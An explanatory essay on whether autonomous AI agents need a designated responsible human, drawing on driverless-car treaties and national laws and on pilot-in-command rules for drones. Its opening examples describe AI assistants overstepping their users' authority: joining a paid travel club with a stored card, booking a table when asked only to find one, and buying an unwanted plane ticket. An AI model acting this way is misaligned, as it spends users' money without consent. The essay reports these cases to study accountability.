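# Must every autonomous AI agent have a designated responsible human?

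## What would it mean for an AI agent to have a designated responsible human?

A designated responsible human is a person on record, before anything goes wrong, as answerable for what a particular automated system does. Drivers, pilots in command and ships' masters have long filled this role in road traffic law, aviation and shipping. AI agents, which book, buy and send things online for their users, have no settled equivalent, and regulators, lawyers and managers disagree about whether they need one.

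Suppose a user asks an AI travel assistant to book a trip to Lisbon for under £400. The assistant finds a £310 fare that only members of a travel club can buy, so it joins the club with the user's stored card and books the flight. Membership costs £40 a month for two years, so the user now owes £960 in fees on top of the fare. Who is responsible for those fees?

Smaller versions of this have already happened. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, retells a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, and Yeh got a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

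### What makes it an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in other systems without a person approving each step. Trent (2026) explains in *Don't Blame the Bot* that programmers of older software supplied both the goal and the method, but with an agent, people supply the goal and often leave the method open.

A fixed-step booking program might query three airlines, sort the fares and fill in one form. It cannot join a travel club, because no programmer wrote that step, and if it books the wrong flight, someone can look for the faulty line of code and whoever wrote it. In the Lisbon case there is no such line, because nobody told the assistant whether to join anything.

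*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its goals are harder, its surroundings are more complex, it adapts better to surprises and it needs less supervision. According to the paper, no clear line separates agents from other AI systems, so somebody would have to choose a threshold for any rule about "every" agent.

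It is also hard to decide what counts as one agent. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on a person who gives one task to one agent, which then divides the work among thousands of subagents. No human can easily reconstruct the steps afterward. Would each subagent need its own entry on a register, or would one entry cover them all?

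### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement about AI agents comes from the different meanings of "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in a 1968 story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for everyone's safety, meaning it was his job, and responsible for losing the ship, meaning he caused the loss. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts found him responsible for a crime and, separately, for the loss of life and property.

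Hart's captain carried all of this himself. With an AI agent the pieces can land on different people, so it helps to separate four senses:

- Operational responsibility is the duty to run a system safely and to intervene when needed.
- Answerability is the duty to explain what the system did and why.
- Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm, which may or may not depend on fault.
- Culpability is being at fault in a way that justifies blame or criminal punishment.

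Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer, which makes the AI model, from the deployer, which builds and runs a service on top of it, and from the user, who gives the agent its task. Suppose the deployer behind the Lisbon booking is a travel company that pays a contractor to watch its agents overnight. The contractor's shift supervisor can stop the agents, so the supervisor has operational responsibility. The travel company has told its regulator that its head of compliance will explain any incident, so she is answerable. A court orders the travel company to refund the £960, which makes the company liable. The culpable person is a manager at the developer, who saw in testing that the model kept signing up for paid schemes and released it without a warning.

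These are four different parties, and none of them is the user. If the travel company announced that its assistant had "a responsible human", customers would still not know whether that person could stop the assistant, explain its actions or pay for its mistakes.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar scheme from Hart's and keeps one sense of responsibility that a machine can have, causal responsibility. The assistant caused the contract, but in this scheme being a cause is necessary for liability and for blame, not sufficient for either. Johnson defines liability more broadly. Under strict liability, a company can owe money for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Lawmakers therefore have considerable freedom in deciding who pays. They have much less freedom in deciding who is at fault, because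 fault depends on what a person did, knew and could have done. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" where nobody seems to meet those conditions.

### Naming someone beforehand, attributing the act afterwards

The travel company can owe a refund because it is a legal person, an entity that the law treats as able to hold duties and be sued. The assistant is neither a legal person nor a natural person, which is a human being. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system counts an AI system as a legal person. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an overview by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports a practical objection to giving AI systems that status: software cannot pay damages or go to jail, so any penalty would end up with a human owner or an insurer.

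Designating a responsible human means putting a name on a register, a contract or a form before the agent starts work. This is different from attribution, in which a legal rule treats what the agent has already done as the act of a particular person or company. If an agent clicks to join a travel club, for example, a court might treat the click as the user's own, because the user handed over their card, or as the travel company's, even if no name was on file.

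New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of workers' tips. Farrar reports that nobody at City Hall had written that answer, and journalists and watchdogs had to ask afterward who was legally responsible for it. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues would require the agency behind such a bot to fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed, an approach that doesn't need a designated human.

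Designation can also make a person answerable for more than their own conduct. If the travel company's head of compliance started on Monday, she may have to explain a contract that the assistant signed the Friday before.

### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that a human must be responsible for every AI agent could mean any of these:

1. Some person or company must always be answerable for what the agent does.
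2. A named human being must be answerable for it.
3. That named human must also be able to intervene.

These are weak, middle and strong versions of one demand. Anyone who accepts the strong version also accepts the other two, but an argument for a weaker version does not support a stronger one. The travel company can apologise, explain and pay without any individual's name on a form, which satisfies the weak version but gives no reason to accept the middle one.

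The weak version is widely accepted. Clifford Chance describes a worldwide consensus for keeping humans accountable "one way or another". In October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent tests. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) quotes the regulator's technology director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely, who advises boards on governance, also supports the middle version, telling companies to name an accountable owner for every agent they deploy. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the same advice appears throughout current management guidance.

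### Where the demand comes from

Its best-known precursor is stricter than any of the three. A page from a 1979 IBM training session reportedly stated that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The evidence for the page is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to an image that a Twitter user posted in February 2017. Someone had found the original among their father's work papers, but a flood destroyed it in 2019, and IBM's corporate archives searched several times without finding a copy. The failed searches are only weak evidence against the page, since IBM branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, now quotes the line and credits it to a 1979 training manual.

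Whoever wrote the page reasoned that because a machine can't be held accountable, it must not make decisions. People who want a designated human today accept the same premise but conclude that a machine may make decisions if a person is accountable for them.

The blog post *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* disputes the premise that computers can't be held accountable, arguing that people really mean nobody can socially punish a computer. The post concedes that this is true, but argues that punishment is only a means to an end and that we can monitor and correct software far more closely than we can people. This is a fair point about correction, but it leaves open who does the correcting and who pays the £960.

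A recognisable version of the modern demand for a responsible human dates from 2010, when a group of British researchers drafted five rules for robotics, later formally published as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The fifth rule is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group chose to follow the model of cars, for which a British government agency records a registered keeper, rather than that of cats and dogs, which needed no registered owner. One suggestion was a searchable online licence for each robot, naming the manufacturer and "the responsible human who acquired it". The group did not expect the name to settle a dispute, because a designer and a user might share the fault.

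OpenAI's white paper opens with an example much like the Lisbon booking. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Shavit and colleagues name four parties that could have prevented this. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld purchasing power from the agent, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the loss falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it. They propose holding "at least one human entity" accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

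The central demand in Shavit and colleagues' paper sounds as if it requires a named human, but a footnote extends it to corporations and other legal entities, so it is only the weak version. The paper also includes parts of the strong version. It suggests that a user should always be able to shut down an agent and any subagents it has started, without the agent interfering, and that the deployer and the data centre operator should serve as backups. Yet it would let many users stay anonymous. Its scheme separates the power to intervene from the name on record, so a person could have one without the other.

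### The case for a name

One argument for naming a responsible human is that it could deter misuse. Shavit and colleagues note that developers and deployers may be unable to stop a criminal from using an agent to defraud strangers, but the criminal may hold back if the fraud is likely to be traced to him. They propose giving each running agent an identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to the person it acts for. A bank could require this identifier before transferring money.

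Victims also need someone to contact. The Lisbon user can at least write to the travel company, but a stranger harmed by an agent may not know whose agent it was. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a "flood of activity without any responsible entity behind it". Boden and colleagues saw merit in a register because it gave an aggrieved person "a place to start".

People also take more care when a job is clearly theirs, and in a company a job can easily be nobody's. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, took senior executives through a simulated crisis at a mock company and found that its staff had assumed someone was responsible for oversight without assigning anyone. Records were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done, and supplier contracts did not specify who was responsible for its errors. The exercise shows how the problem arises, but it is weak evidence of how often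 real companies have it. Vogel wants companies to decide before launch who investigates an assistant's unauthorised actions, who can halt it and how users get their money back.

These arguments do not all require the same kind of person. A contact with no control over the agent can still help a victim if she answers the phone and knows where to send the complaint. Deterrence and care work only on someone who could have acted differently. Even then, a named human cannot stop an incident that nobody has noticed. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, kept by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light.

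### When the name is only a name

Nominal responsibility is responsibility that someone holds on paper without the information, authority, time or means to carry it out. A scapegoat is someone blamed for a failure that others had more power to prevent. Nominal responsibility can exist for years without an accident or blame, but a person becomes a scapegoat only after a failure, and may have had some real power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who becomes the scapegoat when a largely automated system fails.

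SmarterArticles warns of a danger in the current management advice to name an owner for each agent. A company that does so knows whom to call, but not necessarily who was in control. The owner may be an employee who neither designed the system nor had much power to stop it.

Porter and colleagues offer criteria for distinguishing a real role from a nominal one. The duty should be clear and suited to its context, the person should be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Their example of an unrealistic duty is requiring a driver to take over instantly from an automated car. For blame, they add further conditions: the person helped cause the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

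Suppose the contractor's shift supervisor watches 400 AI travel assistants at once and sees each contract only after an assistant has signed it. She has a stop button and a job title, but her responsibility for this kind of harm is nominal. If the travel company then dismisses her and tells the user that the cause was human error, she is a scapegoat. Suppose instead that the system holds every contract longer than a month until she approves it, that she has few enough to read properly, and that her employer does not penalise her for refusing. If she then approves the travel club contract without reading the terms, a good part of the blame is hers.

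## Who is the driver when a car drives itself?

Road traffic law gives every vehicle a responsible human by requiring it to have a driver. Two road traffic treaties, the Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968, contain this rule and require the driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Smith counts 133 countries that belong to at least one of the treaties, including 47 that belong to both, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020). Vellinga points out in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law* (2019) that member countries have to base their national traffic rules on these treaties. The Vienna text uses the word "driver" more than 140 times.

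In an ordinary car, one person, the driver, is responsible in most senses of the word. The driver has to operate the car safely, gets the ticket for an illegal turn, and may face a lawsuit or prosecution if the turn injures someone. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat. Private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 such taxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in a CTV News report.

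### Does a driverless car have a driver?

Governments have disagreed about this since the early 2000s, and Smith describes three competing readings of the treaties. The strictest reading counts only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate as a driver, so at least some automated vehicles don't have one. A looser reading counts anyone who can choose the destination or tell the vehicle to stop, so every automated vehicle can have a driver. Other governments argue that the treaties were not written with automated driving in mind, so the requirement to have a driver does not apply.

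Smith notices that a country's reading of its treaty tends to follow its legal habits. Civil law countries that have copied the Vienna Convention into their national codes lean towards the strict reading, while common law countries that belong only to the Geneva Convention read theirs more loosely. Governments that think they can get an amendment through are also more willing to say the treaty needs one.

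Vellinga argues that an automated vehicle has no driver in the treaties' sense. The Vienna Convention's definition of a driver as "any person who drives" is circular, so she looks at how national courts use the word. Dutch courts interpret it broadly. They count a passenger as the driver at the moment of pulling the handbrake, and they also count someone who walks beside a car with its engine running and steers through the open window. Both people's actions immediately change the vehicle's speed or direction.

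She then considers who could count as the driver. The treaties require a driver to hold a driving permit and to be physically and mentally fit, which shows that they were written with a human in mind. This rules out both the manufacturer and the software. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, told Google in 2016 that the driver could be "whatever" is doing the driving, but it was interpreting technical standards, which usually give the driver no duties. The user is human, but only picks a destination and cannot make the car brake, swerve or turn left at a given moment.

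This reading fits the wording better than the looser one. A passenger in an ordinary taxi also chooses the destination and can ask to stop, but nobody thinks the passenger is driving. Vellinga considers getting around the problem by treating the start button as one of the vehicle's controls, so that whoever presses it becomes the driver. This would satisfy the treaties on paper, but the person given a driver's duties may be reading in the back seat when the car makes an illegal turn, and would be responsible only in name.

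Another of her proposals is to stop looking for a driver. Traffic rules would apply to the vehicle, and the law would separately make a person or company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle obeys them, much as it does for aircraft and ships. But she prefers the Dutch legal doctrine of *functioneel daderschap*, under which a court can treat someone as having committed an act that another person physically carried out.

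Smith suggests that in future the driver could be a company. The businesses that deploy automated vehicles will continue to supervise them, update their software and maintain their data, so in a sense these businesses will be driving the vehicles. This is consistent with Vellinga's account of the treaties as written, because Smith is describing what a later law might do.

### Article 34 bis, clause by clause

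In 2020 eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a solution, and the resulting Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention has been in force since 14 July 2022. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) gives the full two-sentence text.

The article provides that the old requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" under certain conditions. In law, to deem something true is to treat it as true for a particular purpose, whether or not it is.

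The requirement for a driver is deemed met only while the vehicle "is using an automated driving system". Such a system is hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control covers steering and speed, watching the road, responding to traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A car with lane keeping and cruise control does not qualify if a human still has to watch the road. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) confirms in its explanatory memorandum that driver assistance systems stay under a separate provision. If a human takes back control during a journey, the vehicle needs a real driver again.

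Condition (a) requires the system to comply with technical rules on how vehicles are built. These can be a country's own rules or international rules the country has accepted.

Condition (b) requires the system to comply with "domestic legislation governing operation". According to the memorandum, a country can add any further requirements it likes under this condition. It could require a human supervisor in a control room, for example, or a licensed company.

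The last sentence limits the article's effect to the territory of the country whose rules apply. A driverless taxi that is lawful in France may therefore still be unlawful in Belgium, which does not have to accept automated vehicles just because France does.

The article treats the requirement for a driver as met without making the software, a manufacturer or a passenger the driver. The consolidated treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, still defines a driver as a person who drives, even with the two new definitions added. Whether anyone takes over the driver's responsibilities depends on national law under condition (b).

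The odd wording was deliberate. Changes to the Geneva Convention need the positive acceptance of two-thirds of its members, and none has succeeded in more than seventy years. If the Vienna Convention had simply exempted automated vehicles from needing a driver, anyone could have argued that the nearly identical sentence in the Geneva Convention still prohibited them. A country in both treaties would then have had to claim that the same car had a driver under one and none under the other. The word "deemed" avoids this problem. As Smith explains, governments could regard the article as either changing the law or confirming it, depending on whether they thought the treaty already allowed driverless cars.

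Some governments wanted a separate treaty on automated driving instead, which could turn the UN's existing recommendations into binding duties. A UN expert group has been drafting one slowly, and no such treaty is in force. The timetable in the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) listed a session as late as 9 December 2025. Smith pointed out in 2020 that even if a new treaty is finished, a country that believes the old treaties forbid driverless cars cannot escape its obligations under them by joining the new one unless all their other members join too.

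### What the 2026 UN rules ask of manufacturers

The technical rules in condition (a) became much more substantial in June 2026, when a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global safety rules for automated driving systems. The new rules cover vehicles that can do all the driving in at least some conditions, such as on a motorway, even if they later hand control back to a human.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts, describes how a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company needs a safety management system to find and control risks from design to retirement. It also has to write a "safety case", a structured set of claims about the vehicle, each supported by arguments and evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads,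 and regulators audit the company to check whether it has considered every situation it could reasonably foresee. Once the vehicles are on sale, the company must monitor them and report serious safety events. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety data, which would be important for working out afterwards why a taxi turned where it did.

These rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and later monitoring. Even the central standard is open to interpretation. The draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it works out what a competent and careful driver would do, and would not presume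 any method better than another. This is sensible for a technology that is changing quickly, but it gives the manufacturer a large part in defining the standard it has to meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, officials expected in May 2026 to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

The UN rules thus still use the human driver as a standard of comparison. They assign the duties to manufacturers and let each country decide who gets a ticket or pays an injured cyclist.

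Reports differed on when the rules would take effect. CTV News reported January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take roughly a month. Much of the confusion arises because the forum put nearly the same requirements into two instruments, under two agreements with different members.

One is UN Regulation No. 185, made under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and the UK. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the members the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have chosen to apply it later.

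The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template with no common start date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that such a regulation is established as soon as the members vote for it, and each country then begins its own process of writing some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing. The one-month figure from UN News matches neither timetable.

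### Four replacements for the driver

National laws have filled the empty seat in quite different ways.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle that the government authorises to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company, most likely the manufacturer or the software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence for the job.

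Some of these cars will still need a person in the driving seat, perhaps to take over at the end of a motorway, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed, and it never covers matters like insurance. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as a taxi with an empty driving seat, the Act provides for a licensed operator, again usually a company, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. In 2025 the government announced that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027.

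Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires each autonomous vehicle to have a technical supervisor, defined as a natural person who can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not drive and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it has to stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself. The vehicle's keeper, typically the taxi company, has to maintain it and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks.

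Of the four schemes, this comes closest to the strong version of the demand for a responsible human, in which a named person must also be able to intervene. But she has less power than a driver, because she can refuse a manoeuvre only if the vehicle submits it for her approval first.

Japan gives duties to both a company and a person. Under amendments to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023, a company that wants to run vehicles without a driver needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The company must also appoint an operation supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or monitor it remotely. The supervisor checks that the automated system is working and stops the vehicle if it isn't. After an accident, a remote supervisor has to alert the fire service and the police and send someone to the scene. Much of the job is what a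 driver would do after a crash, such as staying at the scene, calling for help and talking to the police. An automated driving system can't do most of that, so the company needs a person to do it.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Under a state law passed the year before, officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic rule have been able, since July 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. Companies that install their own driving systems in cars made by another company also count as manufacturers. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless operation.

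### A driverless taxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger in the back turns left where a sign forbids it and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. Nobody at the taxi company told the car to turn. The company has all the permits it needs, and the British scheme is fully in force.

When a self-driving car breaks a traffic law in California, a police officer can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice resembles a ticket but carries no automatic fine. However, the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer receives many notices or a sufficiently serious one.

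The British Act treats the turn as a traffic infraction by the vehicle. No individual gets a ticket, and the regulator deals with the companies. It can fine the authorised self-driving entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. It can also penalise the licensed operator for failing in its own duties. Similarly, Japan's public safety commission can instruct the company and suspend or revoke its permit.

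In Germany, an ordinary fine for an illegal turn goes to the driver, but the technical supervisor of a self-driving car does not count as its driver. The statute requires the vehicle to be able to obey the rules that normally apply to drivers. An illegal turn is therefore evidence that the vehicle does not meet its technical requirements, and the federal motor authority can then suspend its operating permit. The keeper or the supervisor could be fined only for breaching a duty of their own.

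No human gets a ticket for the turn itself under any of the four schemes, but an order to correct the software can partly make up for this. A fine and penalty points might make one driver more careful at that junction, but every taxi in the fleet runs the same software, so correcting it can prevent the same turn everywhere.

In Britain, the taxi's insurer pays the cyclist. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is directly liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, although she may receive less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the company that wrote the software.

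German law makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries that its operation causes, even without proof of fault. For autonomous driving, the liability limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million, twice the usual figure. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and it must also cover the technical supervisor.

In Japan, the party that operates a vehicle for its own benefit must compensate anyone the vehicle injures. The taxi company could avoid liability only by proving that it had taken due care, that the cyclist or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. After an illegal turn, the company would have little chance of proving all three.

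The Californian cyclist has the hardest task, at least on paper, because she has to sue and must normally prove that a company was negligent or that the vehicle was defective. The illegal turn would help her case considerably. If she wins, she should be able to collect damages, since California requires a company to have $5 million in insurance or other financial backing before it can test such vehicles.

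In all four places, the cyclist can get compensation even if no one named a responsible human in advance. She needs to identify a company or an insurer, which she can do through the number plate.

Prosecutors could not realistically charge the passenger, since she only asked for a ride. There is also no safety driver to charge, as there was when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors would have to look for someone whose own conduct was criminal.

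Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence for the companies to give the regulator false safety information or withhold required information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company must also nominate an individual who answers for this information and can be prosecuted too. The scheme therefore makes a designated person responsible for the information about the vehicle, not for driving it. That person could be prosecuted if the developer hid test results showing that its software misread certain signs, but there may be nobody to prosecute if the developer disclosed everything and the software still failed.

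California has no equivalent nominee, so a prosecutor there would have to rely on general criminal law. Federal prosecutors did charge Cruise with submitting a false report about a crash in October 2023, in which one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty in a deal that deferred the prosecution.

The Japanese operation supervisor could face punishment for failing to do what the law requires after an accident. She could also be investigated for negligence if her screen showed that the system had failed and she let the taxi carry on. But if the system appeared to be working normally until the taxi turned, she had no reason to stop it.

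The German case depends on whether the technical supervisor approved the turn. If the taxi turned without consulting anyone, she did nothing wrong, and prosecutors would have to look for negligence among the people who built or maintained the vehicle. German criminal law applies only to individuals, although the authorities can fine a company for what its managers do. Suppose instead that roadworks blocked the way, and the taxi stopped, proposed the forbidden left turn and sent the supervisor a video that showed the cyclist approaching. If she approved the turn without looking properly, she could be charged with negligently causing bodily injury. She would then be on trial for her own decision, made when she had the information in front of her and could have refused.

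## Who is in command of an aircraft with no pilot on board?

In aviation the responsible human is the pilot in command, who does not have to be flying the aircraft. An airline captain stays in command while the first officer or the autopilot steers. Unlike the drivers in the Dutch court cases, a captain can be responsible for a whole flight without touching the controls.

The international rule on who commands an aircraft is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind most civil aviation law. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets detailed standards in the treaty's annexes. Under Annex 2, the pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not" and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The operator, such as an airline, designates this pilot, or the owner does for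 a private flight.

In the United States, under rule 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks. A separate airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the captain authority "without limitation" over the rest of the crew during the flight.

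### Why authority and responsibility go together

*Who's the Boss*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), compares this authority to that of captains in the days of sailing ships. It points out that rule 91.3 gives pilots advance permission to break the rules, and that this permission comes with heavy responsibility.

The arrangement has a practical purpose in an emergency, when somebody has to decide within seconds and everyone else needs to know whose decision counts. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus that had just left LaGuardia Airport in New York. A controller offered runways at two airports, but Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that the plane could not reach them and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. He did not need the controller's permission, and if he had misjudged the distance, he would have had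 to answer for it.

It is also fairer. If a controller could order a captain to try for a runway and the captain could not refuse, blaming the captain for the resulting crash would make little sense.

In the United States, the pilot in command of an airline flight and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight, and the airline is responsible for operational control. The pilot in command may also not know what the aircraft's automation will do. Boeing had not told pilots about the software that repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in 2018, and the pilots of Air France 447 had to take over without warning in 2009 when iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect.

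### The pilot moves to the ground

The Chicago Convention has provided for pilotless aircraft since 1944. Under Article 8, an aircraft may fly without a pilot over a member country only with that country's special authorisation. Aviation therefore never needed an equivalent of Article 34 bis, the Vienna Convention's clause on driverless cars.

Command never depended on having hands on the controls, so regulators could move it to the ground with few changes. American rule 107.19, in force since 2016, requires every flight of a drone weighing less than 55 pounds to have a designated "remote pilot in command". She is directly responsible for the drone and has final authority over it, almost exactly as in rule 91.3. She must also be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the regulations, a requirement that nobody needed to spell out for a pilot in a cockpit. And she must ensure that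 the drone will not put people or property in undue danger if she loses control of it.

This is the strong version of the demand for a responsible human, and the other rules in Part 107, which includes 107.19, make it realistic. The remote pilot has to pass a knowledge test to get a certificate. Unless the regulator grants a waiver, she must fly only one drone at a time and keep it in sight. But she has one less incentive to avoid a crash than a pilot on board, because she wouldn't be in the aircraft.

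The arrangement suits a photographer with one drone better than a company with two hundred. According to the trade publication DroneLife, Part 107 makes the individual responsible even when flying for a company. Waivers for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, which made that person responsible for flights the company had planned and staffed.

ICAO has extended the same role to international flights. It calls an unmanned aircraft with a pilot on the ground a "remotely piloted aircraft", and expects the operator to put one remote pilot in command. On a long flight, pilots at different ground stations may have to hand over the aircraft, so the operator has to keep track of who is in command at any moment.

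In 2024 ICAO's Council adopted rules for companies that operate aircraft with no pilot on board, as Part IV of Annex 6. ICAO described the rules as the "basic building blocks" of an international framework. They require a company to hold an operator certificate, similar to an airline's. Uniting Aviation, ICAO's news site, reports that the standards apply from 26 November 2026. They cover international flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*, so they don't apply to a drone filming a wedding.

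The framework is still incomplete. In another report, Unmanned Airspace lists remote pilots' licences, airworthiness and safety management among the finished parts. ICAO was still working on the equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft, and on the radio links between pilot and aircraft. A remote pilot exercises her authority through these systems. If the link fails, she is still in command but cannot send the aircraft instructions, and has to rely on whatever she or the manufacturer programmed it to do.

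### Flights that nobody can interrupt

A remotely piloted aircraft may fly its whole route on software while the pilot only watches. In a 2011 circular, ICAO defined an aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene as an "autonomous aircraft". It left these aircraft out of its plans for integrating unmanned aircraft with other traffic because it considered the remote pilot's functions essential to safety. ICAO's test is therefore whether a human can intervene, however much of the flying is automated. A country can still authorise an autonomous aircraft over its own territory, but ICAO's rules on remote pilots do not put anyone in command of it.

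European Union drone rules from 2019 also define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A company that needs an authorisation for its flights must normally designate a remote pilot for each one. For an autonomous operation, it must instead properly allocate the remote pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight.

Some of those tasks are easy to allocate. One employee can check the weather and another the airspace. But once the drone is in the air, nobody can steer it away from a helicopter, so the software has to do it. The people who designed and tested the software can answer for how well it avoids helicopters in general, but they cannot intervene when one approaches.

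### Part 108 drops the pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed to drop the role of pilot even for flights that a human can interrupt. The proposal, known as Part 108, covers drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Companies now mostly need waivers or exemptions for such flights. The FAA (2025) published the proposal in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025, describing it as a "predictable and clear pathway" to routine large-scale flights.

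The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists parcel delivery, farming and infrastructure inspection among the permitted uses. The drones would fly at low altitude and could not carry people. According to an FAA fact sheet, they could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including the load, about as much as a light two-seat aeroplane.

Part 108 has no pilot in command. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) describes responsibility moving from the remote pilot to the organisation. The organisation would hold a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. It would also have to fill two jobs. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the whole operation and be responsible for its safety. Flight coordinators would oversee individual aircraft and be able to intervene.

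Neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need an FAA certificate. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, reports that a flight coordinator would need five hours of experience on the model of drone being flown, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. She would then need five hours a year to stay current.

The FAA's main reason for dropping the pilot is that pilots have less and less to do. In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency says the industry relies increasingly on technology to keep flights safe, partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could take control from inside the aircraft. Commercial UAV News considers this a break with all the older rules, which mention radios, radar and altimeters only as equipment that helps a human pilot.

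The FAA accurately describes how delivery drones work, and it is right that a coordinator who looks after an automated drone does not need a pilot's hand skills. But its argument shows only that she will rarely intervene. Those interventions may still be difficult, because the software will already have dealt with the simple problems.

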